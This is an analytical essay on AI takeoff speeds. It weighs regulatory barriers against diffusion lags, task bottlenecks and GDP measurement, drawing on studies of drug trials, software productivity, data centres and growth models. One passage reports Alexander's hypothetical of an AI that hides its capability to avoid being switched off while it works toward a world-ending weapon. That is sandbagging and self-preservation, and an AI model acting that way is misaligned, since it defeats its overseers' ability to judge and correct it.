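Drug development has some steps that AI can speed up and others that it mostly can't. Researchers have to find a biological target, design a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in the laboratory and in animals. They then run human trials in three phases, first for safety, then for signs that the drug works, then for proof in a large group. These trials usually take most of a decade. Finally, a regulator reviews the results. In the United States, the FDA aims to complete a standard review in about ten months and a priority review in about six, counted from when it accepts the application.

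Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease, and to design a drug for it, now called rentosertib. By the company's account, this took about 18 months and produced a candidate in early 2021. Results appeared in June 2025 from a phase 2 trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Testing the drug this far took more than twice as long as the work AI had sped up, and a trial large enough to prove that the drug works still lay ahead.

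Regulation accounts for only part of the time it takes to test a new drug. A 12-week trial takes 12 weeks under any law, and finding patients with a rare disease takes longer. The law requires a company to finish its trials before it sells the drug, but doctors would want most of the same evidence without that requirement, because about nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

The division is clearer for the Covid-19 vaccines, because governments and companies were in a hurry. Moderna settled on its vaccine design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The FDA authorised it on 18 December, 340 days later.

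| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Days | Share of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| From design to the first volunteer's injection | 63 | 19% |
| Early trials, until the large trial began | 133 | 39% |
| Large trial, until the first results | 112 | 33% |
| Preparing the application | 14 | 4% |
| FDA review | 18 | 5% |

Abolishing the official review, the most obviously bureaucratic part, would have saved 18 days. The trials took about eight months, and how much of that counts as regulatory delay depends on what you think the law should have allowed. If people had been free to buy the vaccine when the large trial began, they could have had it nearly five months sooner, although few doses existed then. Researchers could also have deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for enough people in a trial of 30,000 to catch the virus, but regulators and ethicists were not ready to allow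 that in 2020.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that designing a vaccine faster would have made almost no difference, but less right about why. Testing whether the vaccine worked took much of the time. Nobody in 2020 had an AI that could predict this reliably, but such an AI would shorten the wait even under strict regulators, since they could accept smaller trials. Yudkowsky's pessimism about how soon regulators would trust one seems reasonable.

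AI can also raise medical output without making any single drug arrive sooner. Suppose companies can afford to put 100 drugs a year into trials and 10 of them succeed. If AI picks better candidates and 20 succeed, the number of new drugs doubles, even though each one takes as long as before. The delay postpones the benefit by some years but doesn't limit its size. But a delay of most of a decade may keep the benefit out of output until after the point that matters for the doubling test.

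### Software, where almost nothing needs permission

Shulman chose software as an example of a large industry with almost no rules on how companies work. If regulation were the main cause of delay, AI should have raised software output quickly. AI companies also know this industry better than any other, and their models became good at writing code before they became good at most other work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from inside a single company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a batch of proposed changes to the shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before the changes are added. The company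 paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so the researchers regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers who took up AI early were already much more productive, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. This is a difference-in-differences design, called "staggered" because developers started at different times.

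The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of this rise occurred among everyone at the company, whether or not they used AI. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came gradually as the developer used it more. Two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates, one only marginally significant and the other not significant, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

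The gain also depended on how old the code was. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022. In older ones the estimated gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from no effect. The newer code used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason. Most of the world's important software is old, and banks, airlines and hospitals depend on it.

Reviewing the code then became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded by having AI review the code too. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a human looked at fell from 89% to 68%. Many human reviews became approvals without comment. The researchers found no increase in the share of changes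 that developers later had to reverse, although they note that this measure misses many kinds of defect.

None of this required anyone's permission, yet it still took ten months under almost ideal conditions. Habit and organisation caused that lag, which supports the part of Yudkowsky's objection that blames slow adoption and weakens the part that blames the law. But ten months is short, and output would still have time to double if about five years separated useful AI from uncontrollable AI. When reviewers became the bottleneck, the company used more AI to get around it, which is how Christiano expected deployment to speed up. However, the study can't show that better models shorten the lag. The researchers tried to separate the effect of three new models from the effect of practice and couldn't, because they found an equally large effect when they used a made-up release date in a month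 without a new model.

Pull requests are only an intermediate product. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but that releases of finished software rose by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

Under the earlier formula for linked steps of production, if AI makes a share *s* of the work 2.8 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, output rises by 30% when *s* is about 36%. We would expect these figures if writing code were a little over a third of the work of releasing software, and the rest were deciding what to build, testing, coordinating and getting approval. If those other steps stayed the same, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. This is a rough reading of a maximum figure, and teams can change the other steps, as the company in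 He and colleagues' study did with code review. But Yudkowsky's point about linked steps holds here, in an industry with hardly any regulators.

A similar pattern was visible two years earlier. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate, from data on 170,000 developers, that AI wrote 29–30% of the Python functions that American contributors submitted to the code-sharing site GitHub at the end of 2024. Adoption was associated with only a 3.6% increase in the code people contributed each quarter. Some of the AI's code must have replaced code that people would otherwise have written themselves. An industry can therefore use AI for a large share of its tasks while its output rises only slightly, so a small rise in output does not show that something kept AI out.

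The missing downloads are a bigger problem for Christiano's view than the missing releases. More practice and better tools might clear a bottleneck in testing. But if people don't want much more software, the industry can't grow just by making more of it. Faster growth would have to come from new kinds of software that people do want. Downloads are still a poor measure of value, because much valuable software runs inside companies and nobody downloads it from a public site.

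### Data centres and power

Data centres were on Christiano's list of things that AI would help to build, and they also determine how fast AI improves. They need land, planning permission, cooling and a lot of electricity. The typical American power plant that started operating in 2023 had asked to connect to the grid nearly five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Residents also object to data centres because of their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of those projects were delayed rather than stopped.

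Companies have nevertheless built very quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It brought in gas turbines on trailers rather than wait for enough power from the grid. Some were running well before the county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, and environmental groups argued that running them without a permit was illegal. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI ranked the company's second site, Colossus 2, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Running constantly, it would use about as much electricity in a year as 800,000 American homes.

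This arguably weakens Yudkowsky's objection, because "building houses is illegal" doesn't extend to data centres, at least when the company has a great deal of money and the county wants the investment. But the way xAI got its power resembles his Bitcoin example. Because there is a queue for the grid, a company benefits much more from having the money to bypass it than from being able to use the grid 10% more efficiently.

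Companies can't bypass every limit in this way. Texas had been one of the states most welcoming to data centres, but the August 2026 pause on approvals there shows that a government can become stricter once building reaches a large enough scale. A pause like this delays later projects, while the data centres already running continue to train and operate AI.

Permits for houses or taxis slow only the use of AI, while limits on data centres slow AI research as well. A strict national limit on new data centres might therefore make a slow takeoff more likely, as might the slowdown that Kokotajlo proposes, even though the limit would look like regulation holding back growth.

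Up to late 2026, such limits have delayed particular sites, but construction has continued on a huge scale. That supports Yudkowsky's assumption that the barriers would slow the use of AI much more than the building of it. For example, a company could start running nearly a gigawatt of computing in Memphis while commercial driverless taxis were still illegal in Manhattan.

### Ordinary firms, and the case that diffusion is slow anyway

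Most of the economy is less regulated than medicine and less familiar with AI than the software industry. The Census Bureau regularly asks US firms whether they use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share saying yes had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 80% in about ten years. But new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then faster. If AI followed a standard S-shaped curve, the share would reach 80% in about seven years.

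Big companies are further along. The consultancy McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), up from 27% a year before. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Neither survey shows why. Still, no regulator stops a furniture wholesaler from using AI to write its catalogue or chase unpaid invoices, so regulation is unlikely to be the main reason that nearly four in five American firms don't use it.

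Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a different explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and spreading those products through the economy. The last stage depends on how fast people, companies and institutions can change, which is why factories took decades to benefit from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slow mainly for good reasons in areas where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is the medical software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

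Their account includes law too, since regulators are among the institutions that have to adapt. But they see regulation largely as a response to real risks, and even without any rules, a sensible hospital would still want a long trial before relying on the tool. They agree with Yudkowsky that AI will enter the economy slowly, but they reject nearly all the conclusions he draws from this.

Narayanan explained the mechanism in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra. He said that an AI that books travel has to meet unusual situations before it can learn to handle them, and that much of this learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real work. Customers are reluctant to let it learn on them. Mistakes are also more serious when an AI buys things, because it spends real money, whereas a reader can correct an error in a research report. Narayanan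 recalled that when GPT-4 came out, people expected capable personal assistants within a week because they thought only capability was missing. The assistants then ran into unreliability, high costs, missing context and attackers who could hijack them with hidden instructions.

Waymo's record fits this well. Construction zones, police hand signals and school buses are the sort of rare situations a company discovers by driving millions of miles. The software study fits too, since most of the gain came with accumulated use.

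Cotra doubted that the learning would always have to be so slow. She suggested that AI might lack only one or two general abilities, such as noticing its own errors and learning from a few examples. An AI with those abilities could handle unfamiliar situations much as a new employee does, and many applications would become reliable at about the same time. Narayanan said years of slow learning were likely but "not logically required". He would change his mind if a small team could build a reliable shopping agent that was merely too slow and expensive to sell, or if a company could develop some real-world skill almost entirely in the laboratory.

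If reliability comes from experience in each trade, every industry goes through its own deployment lag, and better models shorten it only a little. If it comes from general abilities, the lag could shrink quickly across most of the economy at once, leaving legal barriers as the main obstacle, as they already are for taxis in New York. Law would then matter more in the later stages than the evidence up to 2026 suggests.

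Narayanan and Christiano both expect gradual change, but the change Christiano describes would be the most dramatic economic event in history. Although Narayanan called slow takeoff "core to my thinking", he expects change to take decades. If growth never reached 19% a year, his scenario would count as no takeoff under the doubling test.

Cotra agreed that replacing every job would take a long time, because medicine, law and other regulated fields would adopt AI last. She was more worried about where the first explosive effects would appear, and pointed out that neither regulation nor customers' preferences would hold back illegitimate and harmful uses. She also worried that AI companies would direct their systems almost entirely towards AI and hardware research. A company might not bother to build a good personal assistant now if it expected that to be much easier after a burst of progress.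 AI would then have little effect on the economy until very late, much as Yudkowsky predicts, but because of companies' priorities rather than regulation, which he considers the main cause.

Narayanan thought this unlikely, because he believes much of the learning has to come from deployment, and because AI companies had already put far more work into products than they had hoped to. Cotra asked whether he would think differently if the companies' internal records showed AI systems quickly gaining the authority to lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move significant amounts of money. He said this would "substantially change" his views.

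## Limits on output that do not come from regulation

A commenter on Dourado's essay suggested that people who expect a slow takeoff with economic consequences should instead expect a "slow takeoff without economic consequences". Under the doubling test, that phrase contradicts itself, because a takeoff is slow only if output doubles. But the commenter had a sensible possibility in mind, which is that AI improves gradually for years while output stays near its trend. This could happen even with no rules on AI. AI might start out as too small a part of the economy to matter, the work it can't do might hold back the rest, or the things it makes cheap might count for little in the statistics.

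### A fast-growing sector that starts small

In the earlier example from *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, human output is fixed and the boundary between slow and fast takeoff is roughly a threefold yearly increase in AI output. AI output that starts near zero stays too small to affect the total much until shortly before it overtakes human output.

Letting the rest of the economy grow as well gives a more exact limit. Let A be AI output, which multiplies by *m* every year, and let R be the output of everything else, which grows by 3%. The two still simply add, so AI neither helps nor hinders other production. World output first doubles over a year when

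*m*A + 1.03R = 2(A + R),

which means that A has reached 0.97/(*m* − 2) of R. If *m* is 2 or less, this never happens. Even an AI sector that doubles every year can't double the total, because the rest of the economy always drags the average down a little.

For takeoff to be slow, output must also have doubled over the four years before that point:

A + R ≥ 2(A/*m*⁴ + R/1.03⁴).

Given the value of A, this holds only if *m* is below about 3.2. The AI sector's initial size does not matter, because starting smaller only delays the same sequence of events.

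| | AI output triples every year | AI output quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of world output four years before the one-year doubling begins | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| World growth in each of those four years | 6%, 10%, 23%, 52% | 4%, 5%, 12%, 36% |
| Total growth over the four years | 119% | 67% |
| World growth in the next year | 100% | 100% |
| Takeoff | slow | fast |

In the right-hand column, nothing is banned and AI improves at the same rate every year. Yet only two years before output starts to double within a year, the world economy is growing at 5%, which is about what Yudkowsky expected.

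The boundary at 3.2 applies to output measured continuously, and annual figures make it less sharp. The AI sector will usually pass the critical size partway through a year, so it will be larger by the start of the first calendar year in which output doubles, and more growth will already have accumulated. Takeoff then counts as fast for only about a third of the possible starting sizes if AI output quadruples every year, and for about four-fifths if it grows tenfold.

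A long reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, accepts much of the argument. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30%, his estimate when he proposed the test, to 40–50%, though almost all of it was in worlds close to the boundary. He guessed that AI revenue was in the billions of dollars and growing two- to fourfold a year. He thought a slow takeoff very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions before AI became transformative. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

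He gave several reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the adding model implies. AI and people together will produce more than the sum of what each could alone. Companies can't build computers and other equipment as fast as AI improves. Some of AI's recent growth came from rapidly rising investment, which is hard to keep multiplying once it reaches hundreds of billions.

Christiano also saw a reason why AI progress could instead speed up long before AI is a large part of the economy. AI companies may put most of their AI to work on AI research, which only a small minority of people do. Progress could then speed up when AI does the work of millions of people rather than billions. Whether output doubles early would depend on the price that accountants put on AI research, and Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some reasonable measures of output and slow by others.

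The weakest assumption in the model is that *m* stays constant. An AI sector worth $10 billion would have to quadruple every year for nearly seven years to reach $100 trillion. In the last of those years, it would need four times as many chips, power stations and customers, starting from an output of $25 trillion a year. If its growth slowed to threefold a year before AI output was half as large as everything else, takeoff would be slow. Late arrival can therefore make takeoff fast without regulation, but only if the AI sector sustains its early growth rate even at very large scale.

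### Work that AI can't yet do

In the calculation above, AI output grows without limit while everything else carries on as before. But most products need many kinds of work, and AI may be able to do only some of them. Under what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits how much faster the whole job can be done, as in the earlier formula for linked steps of production.

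The Baumol effect is similar, except that prices and spending also adjust. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has been going on for 200 years. In their model, output depends on the amount Xᵢ of each task *i* that gets done:

output = (average of Xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero.

A negative ρ means that no amount of one task can make up for a lack of another. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is then below one. Suppose it is 0.6 and automated goods become ten times cheaper relative to other goods. The ratio of automated goods to other goods that people buy rises about fourfold, so the ratio of spending on them falls by about 60%. The automated part of the economy produces far more but becomes a smaller share of GDP, as has happened with farming.

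Aghion and his co-authors describe two opposing effects. Automating more tasks raises the automated share of GDP, while the falling prices of automated goods reduce it. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Almost everything is eventually automated, but growth stays steady and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. The economists don't predict this outcome. The first effect could instead outweigh the second, and they say that nobody yet knows enough to choose the right assumptions.

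Steady growth of this kind would mean no takeoff, rather than a fast one. Complementary tasks could produce a fast takeoff only if the remaining human tasks held output down and were then all automated at nearly the same time. The formula for linked steps can be used to estimate how quickly this would have to happen. If automated tasks cost nothing and people still do a fraction *r* of the tasks, output is 1/*r* times its original level.

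Suppose AI takes over ten percentage points of all tasks every year. Output first doubles within a year when the human share falls from 20% to 10%. Output had already tripled over the previous four years, as the human share fell from 60% to 20%, so takeoff is slow. The same holds for any even pace, as long as automating the whole economy takes at least about four years. But if AI takes over 40% of tasks gradually and then becomes able to take over the other 60% within months, output rises by two-thirds and then explodes, which is a fast takeoff caused entirely by what AI can do.

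Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to estimate how quickly the remaining tasks will be automated. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Most past growth came from automating more tasks. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

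The economists then run the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, because the last human tasks must be automated first. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it includes what the economists call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks had been automated in each year.

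Their explosive scenario would probably be a slow takeoff. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in this scenario, their fastest, reaches 13% a year by 2040. Under the hyperbolic formula used earlier, an economy growing at 13% reaches infinite output 20 years later if *b* is about 0.4, far below the slow-takeoff limit of 2. Their model doesn't follow that formula exactly, but each doubling would take roughly three-quarters as long as the last, and the takeoff would still count as slow if each took only a quarter as long.

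Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues more cautiously that growth can't accelerate much until the vast majority of the bottleneck tasks are automated, though the same bottlenecks may bring the risks forward. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees about growth but accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly.

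Aghion and his co-authors' formula gives an idea of what it would take for chatbots to more than double GDP despite Baumol effects, as Shulman claimed in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. With an elasticity of 0.6 and unlimited free AI labour for every task that AI can do, the economy's total labour input doubles when AI can do about 24% of tasks if displaced workers move to the other tasks, or about 37% if none of them move. Output also doubles if buildings and equipment keep pace, which would take years of investment. So Shulman's claim is less extravagant than it sounds, but this estimate depends heavily on AI labour being unlimited, and chatbots would have to do a quarter of the work in every part of the economy, including the physical parts.

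In the replies to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano argues that complementarity makes takeoff slower, even though bottlenecks hold output down. He reasons that AI that is useful but can't do everything makes the people working with it more productive, so output rises before AI can replace anyone. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one form of this was enough to guarantee a slow takeoff. In his example, AI handles short tasks while people handle long ones.

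Another participant thought complementarity was low enough to ignore and cited Amdahl's law, presumably to argue that a person in the loop slows a very fast AI so much that the large gains come only when the person leaves. A lawyer who must read every contract that an AI drafts in seconds can perhaps double her output, whereas an AI that needs no lawyer could draft thousands. The participant said they would consider slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about complementarity. The dispute is about whether partial automation is productive enough to raise output before full automation.

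### Goods that become cheap, free or new

Even if AI produces a great deal, national accounts may record only part of it. Suppose statisticians price a fixed basket of goods that costs $100, and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper without changing the other half. The basket now costs $55, so the same income buys 1.82 times as much. If that half instead becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and the same income buys 2.0 times as much. The further thousandfold improvement adds about 10% to measured output, because the unimproved half already accounted for nearly all the cost.

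The LessWrong essay *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* gives an example in which the choice of prices matters even more. People first buy three units of apples and three of brass, at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy fifteen units of brass and still buy three of apples. Output triples when measured at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but rises only 36% at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50.

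Long-run GDP figures often use recent prices, so the essay concludes that real GDP growth mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. Transistors have become perhaps a trillion times cheaper since 1960, yet measured American output has risen only about sixfold. On this view, measured output would seem to grow smoothly even after a huge jump in AI, because statisticians would value the products of that jump at later prices, when they cost almost nothing.

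Chained indices weaken this conclusion considerably. The United States switched to one in 1996, and most rich countries now use them. Statisticians compare each year with the next, updating the weights each time instead of fixing one year's prices, and multiply the results together. The American index takes the geometric mean of growth at the old prices and growth at the new ones. For the apples and brass, that gives a growth factor of 2.02, so output slightly more than doubles.

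With chaining, measured growth depends on how people change their spending. The following figures apply to the basket again:

| Half the basket becomes | Fixed basket | Chained, with an elasticity of 0.6 | Chained, if people keep spending half their income on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times cheaper | 1.8 times the output | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 10,000 times cheaper | 2.0 times | 5.3 times | 100 times |

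In the middle column, the improved half falls from 50% of spending to about 28% and then 2.5%. Its growth counts heavily at first, while people still spend a lot on it, but hardly at all afterwards. Chained figures would therefore show a four-year boom as it happened, even if they did not show later improvements to the same goods. The essay concedes that chaining can record several years of good growth from one dramatically improving sector.

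The difference could still determine whether output counts as having doubled. If a country later recalculated its past output at fixed recent prices, a boom that statisticians had recorded as a doubling could shrink to a rise of a third, as in the brass example. Anyone betting on takeoff speed should probably name the index in advance.

Free goods are harder to capture in GDP. If a student cancels a tutor who charges $200 a month and uses a free chatbot, measured output falls by $200 a month, even if the chatbot teaches better. The advertising or investors' money that pays for the chatbot may add some output back, but not in proportion to what the student gains. New goods are also hard to measure because they have no earlier price to compare with. The essay's example is the smartphone, which had no price in 1960.

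Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if aggregate growth stays slow. He considers AI's effect on productivity in each sector more important than the total, which he sees as a distraction. He may be right about welfare, but there is a limit to how much growth the test could miss because goods are free or new. For a doubling to go entirely unrecorded, those goods would have to be worth as much as everything the world now produces, or about $12,000 per person per year. Smaller measurement errors could easily make a true doubling appear as an 80% rise.

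### A growth model with some of these limits

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts several of these limits into one simulation. The model has three linked parts:

- Investment in chips and research increases the supply of effective computing power, which takes account of both better hardware and better algorithms.
- More computing power lets AI perform a larger fraction of the tasks in the economy, and lets developers run more "digital workers" on each one.
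- Digital workers, people, equipment and a fixed resource such as land produce output, some of which goes back into AI.

In the model, tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, and building equipment faster makes it disproportionately more expensive. A single hypothetical planner makes all investment decisions to benefit a typical household.

In the model used in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the economy grows at two to twenty times the usual 3% a year while automation is under way. Growth may exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, which would double output in four years if it lasted. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50–70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected Baumol effects to matter more, but even much tighter bottlenecks usually failed to prevent the acceleration.

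They then added three more obstacles. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other work. With all three, output grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, a rate that doubles it in six years. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation, so whether this version passes the test depends on how long AI takes to get from 40% of tasks to nearly all of them.

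GATE is a useful counterargument to the claim that complementary tasks alone make rapid growth impossible, but it is much weaker evidence about what will happen. By default, it predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why actual investment is so much lower, but they suggest expected regulation as one possible explanation.

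The technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), lists many omissions from its model. Some make the model too optimistic. The model lets software replace people in physical jobs without robots, and it leaves out shortages of training data and rules that could keep AI out of occupations such as law. Critics also point out that it doesn't include how technologies spread, so AI is used as soon as it is capable. Others make the model too conservative, since AI in it doesn't speed up research outside AI itself.

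The frictions in GATE therefore concern investment and retraining rather than adoption, so the model can't be used to determine whether law or slow-moving organisations matter more. Comparing it with Jones and Tonetti's work does help to locate the disagreement between economists. Jones and Tonetti also treat tasks as complements, but their explosion comes decades later than GATE's. As Bayesian Investor argued, much of the difference comes from how soon each side expects AI to be able to do the tasks, so their forecasts would still differ greatly even if they agreed about the Baumol effect.

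### Telling these causes apart from regulation

Low growth in total output fits all of these explanations as well as it fits Yudkowsky's. More detailed data could separate them.

If AI adds little to growth only because the sector is still small, its contribution should be about its share of output multiplied by its own growth rate. A sector that makes up 0.2% of the economy and quadruples in a year adds about 0.6 percentage points. When the measured effect is close to that, there is no shortfall to attribute to a barrier. If small size is the only limit, people should also be able to buy as much AI as they're willing to pay for in every country where it's sold.

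When complementary tasks that AI can't do limit output, AI's products become cheaper and people use much more of them, but their share of spending falls. Hiring and pay shift towards the tasks AI can't do. Legal restrictions, such as New York's limits on new homes, keep quantities low and prices far above cost. Task bottlenecks should also look similar wherever people use the same technology, whereas legal barriers cause differences between places and sudden shifts when a law changes, as with driverless taxis in Phoenix and New York.

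Direct counts can help detect mismeasurement. If the number of medical consultations, translated pages or working robots rises sharply while measured real output in those industries barely changes, the price index is a likely cause. A large gap between growth calculated at old prices and growth calculated at new prices also suggests a problem with the index.

Housing, health care and education are the hardest cases because they are heavily regulated and depend on work that has been difficult to automate, so their rising prices fit both Baumol's explanation and Yudkowsky's. A fairer comparison would be with services that improve just as slowly but need little permission, such as house cleaning or live music. If the price of a doctor's appointment rises no faster than the price of house cleaning, the Baumol effect may be enough to explain it. If it rises much faster, regulation becomes a more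 likely cause, especially if the gap is smaller in countries that license more doctors.

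## What each side predicted, and what has happened since

Detailed data on prices and quantities may eventually show what is holding AI back in each industry. Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted something they could settle sooner, and Christiano opened their conversation on 14 September 2021 by offering to bet on events up to 2025. They didn't agree on a bet about output that night, partly because of the objection about regulatory barriers.

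### Why a bet was hard to find

Christiano argued that if AI could end the world out of nowhere, it should also produce $100 billion businesses out of nowhere. He later said his "main update from this conversation" was that Yudkowsky expected no such business, because of regulation, local opposition to building and general sluggishness. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the world-ending AI's power might also come from a technical breakthrough that earlier systems lacked.

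If regulation suppresses earnings, AI can improve suddenly without anyone's income jumping, so a lack of sudden fortunes is weak evidence about how AI improves. Christiano said this removed many of the disagreements that would have been easy to specify. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander concludes that Christiano expects steady growth, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, and that these worlds look the same until then.

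Alexander also describes how AI could become more capable without a matching rise in GDP, even without regulation. Suppose an AI with an IQ of 200 doubles its IQ every six months and needs 800 to build a weapon that would kill everyone. If it expects people to switch it off when they learn how capable it is, its best plan is to act less capable for the year it needs to reach 800. Output would then grow more slowly than the AI's real abilities would allow.

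Several years of rapid growth in economic output would still be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view, but ordinary growth is only weak evidence for it, because Christiano also expects ordinary growth until AI becomes a much larger part of the economy.

Christiano still wanted predictions on record and offered to let Yudkowsky pick any topic. He argued, it seems correctly, that if their methods agreed about everything before the end, neither could claim a better record. Yudkowsky worried that on any measurable topic they would both look up the same trend line and extend it. Cotra thought that because Yudkowsky expected AGI so much sooner than Christiano, the two should disagree about something before 2030, but Yudkowsky said he didn't know much about the period before the end.

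### A year of 10% growth

Christiano suggested betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe. He thought such growth was very likely, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to reach.

Yudkowsky and Christiano first had to agree on the normal rate of world growth. Yudkowsky remembered it as about 5% a year, which would make 10% only twice the usual rate, and he thought the threshold was a little low to be sure of. Christiano looked up figures and found 4% in the late 1990s, 5.5% in 2006–2007 and 3–4% since 2010. On those numbers, 10% is a demanding threshold. World growth has never reached 7% in the World Bank's series, which begins in 1961.

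Yudkowsky's worry about a rebound from the pandemic was reasonable. World output fell by about 3% in 2020. If normal growth is 3.5% and output had returned all the way to its old path in 2021, growth that year would have been

1.035² ÷ 0.97 − 1 ≈ 10%.

The recovery was only partial, and output grew by a little over 6%. But a complete recovery would have won Christiano the bet even if AI had contributed nothing to growth.

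Christiano could collect as soon as there was a year of 10% growth, but Yudkowsky could collect only once the world had ended without one. They agreed that they needed a way to give Yudkowsky credit earlier, but didn't work out the details then.

Yudkowsky had already made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that avoids this problem. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance and will be owed $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Christiano could likewise have paid $100 in 2021 and received $200 after the first year of 10% growth caused by AI. Ignoring interest, that is a good deal for anyone who thinks such a year is more likely than not. A deadline would keep Yudkowsky from saying indefinitely that the year hadn't come yet, but it would also let him win merely because AI took longer than expected.

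The bet would also have been easier for Christiano to win than the doubling test. If growth went from 3% to 10% and AI then took over the solar system, he would win the bet even though takeoff had been fast. Yudkowsky was willing to say that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of what Christiano predicted, but he wouldn't have taken it as proof that a four-year doubling was coming.

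### Looking for an earlier disagreement

In their second conversation, on 21 September, Yudkowsky asked Christiano to name the least impressive thing that could not happen before world output had doubled in four years. Christiano first ruled out only things that would themselves cause such a doubling, an answer that was almost true by definition. He then named more specific examples, prototypes of factories that build factories in under two years and "automated researchers who can do ML experiments from 2020 without human input".

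Yudkowsky said that if Tesla were excitedly preparing a factory that could copy itself, including its chips and solar panels, then he and Christiano would clearly be living in the world Christiano predicted. This test could prove Yudkowsky wrong before the end, but it could never prove him right.

The prediction about automated researchers is now the most doubtful. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help. In July, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, described agents that did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original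 researchers rejected both results.

Many machine-learning experiments from 2020 were much simpler than these, so AI can probably already do some of them without help. If Christiano meant a complete researcher who also chooses worthwhile experiments and judges the results, his prediction may still hold. But AI has come close to the threshold he set while world growth has stayed ordinary, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest.

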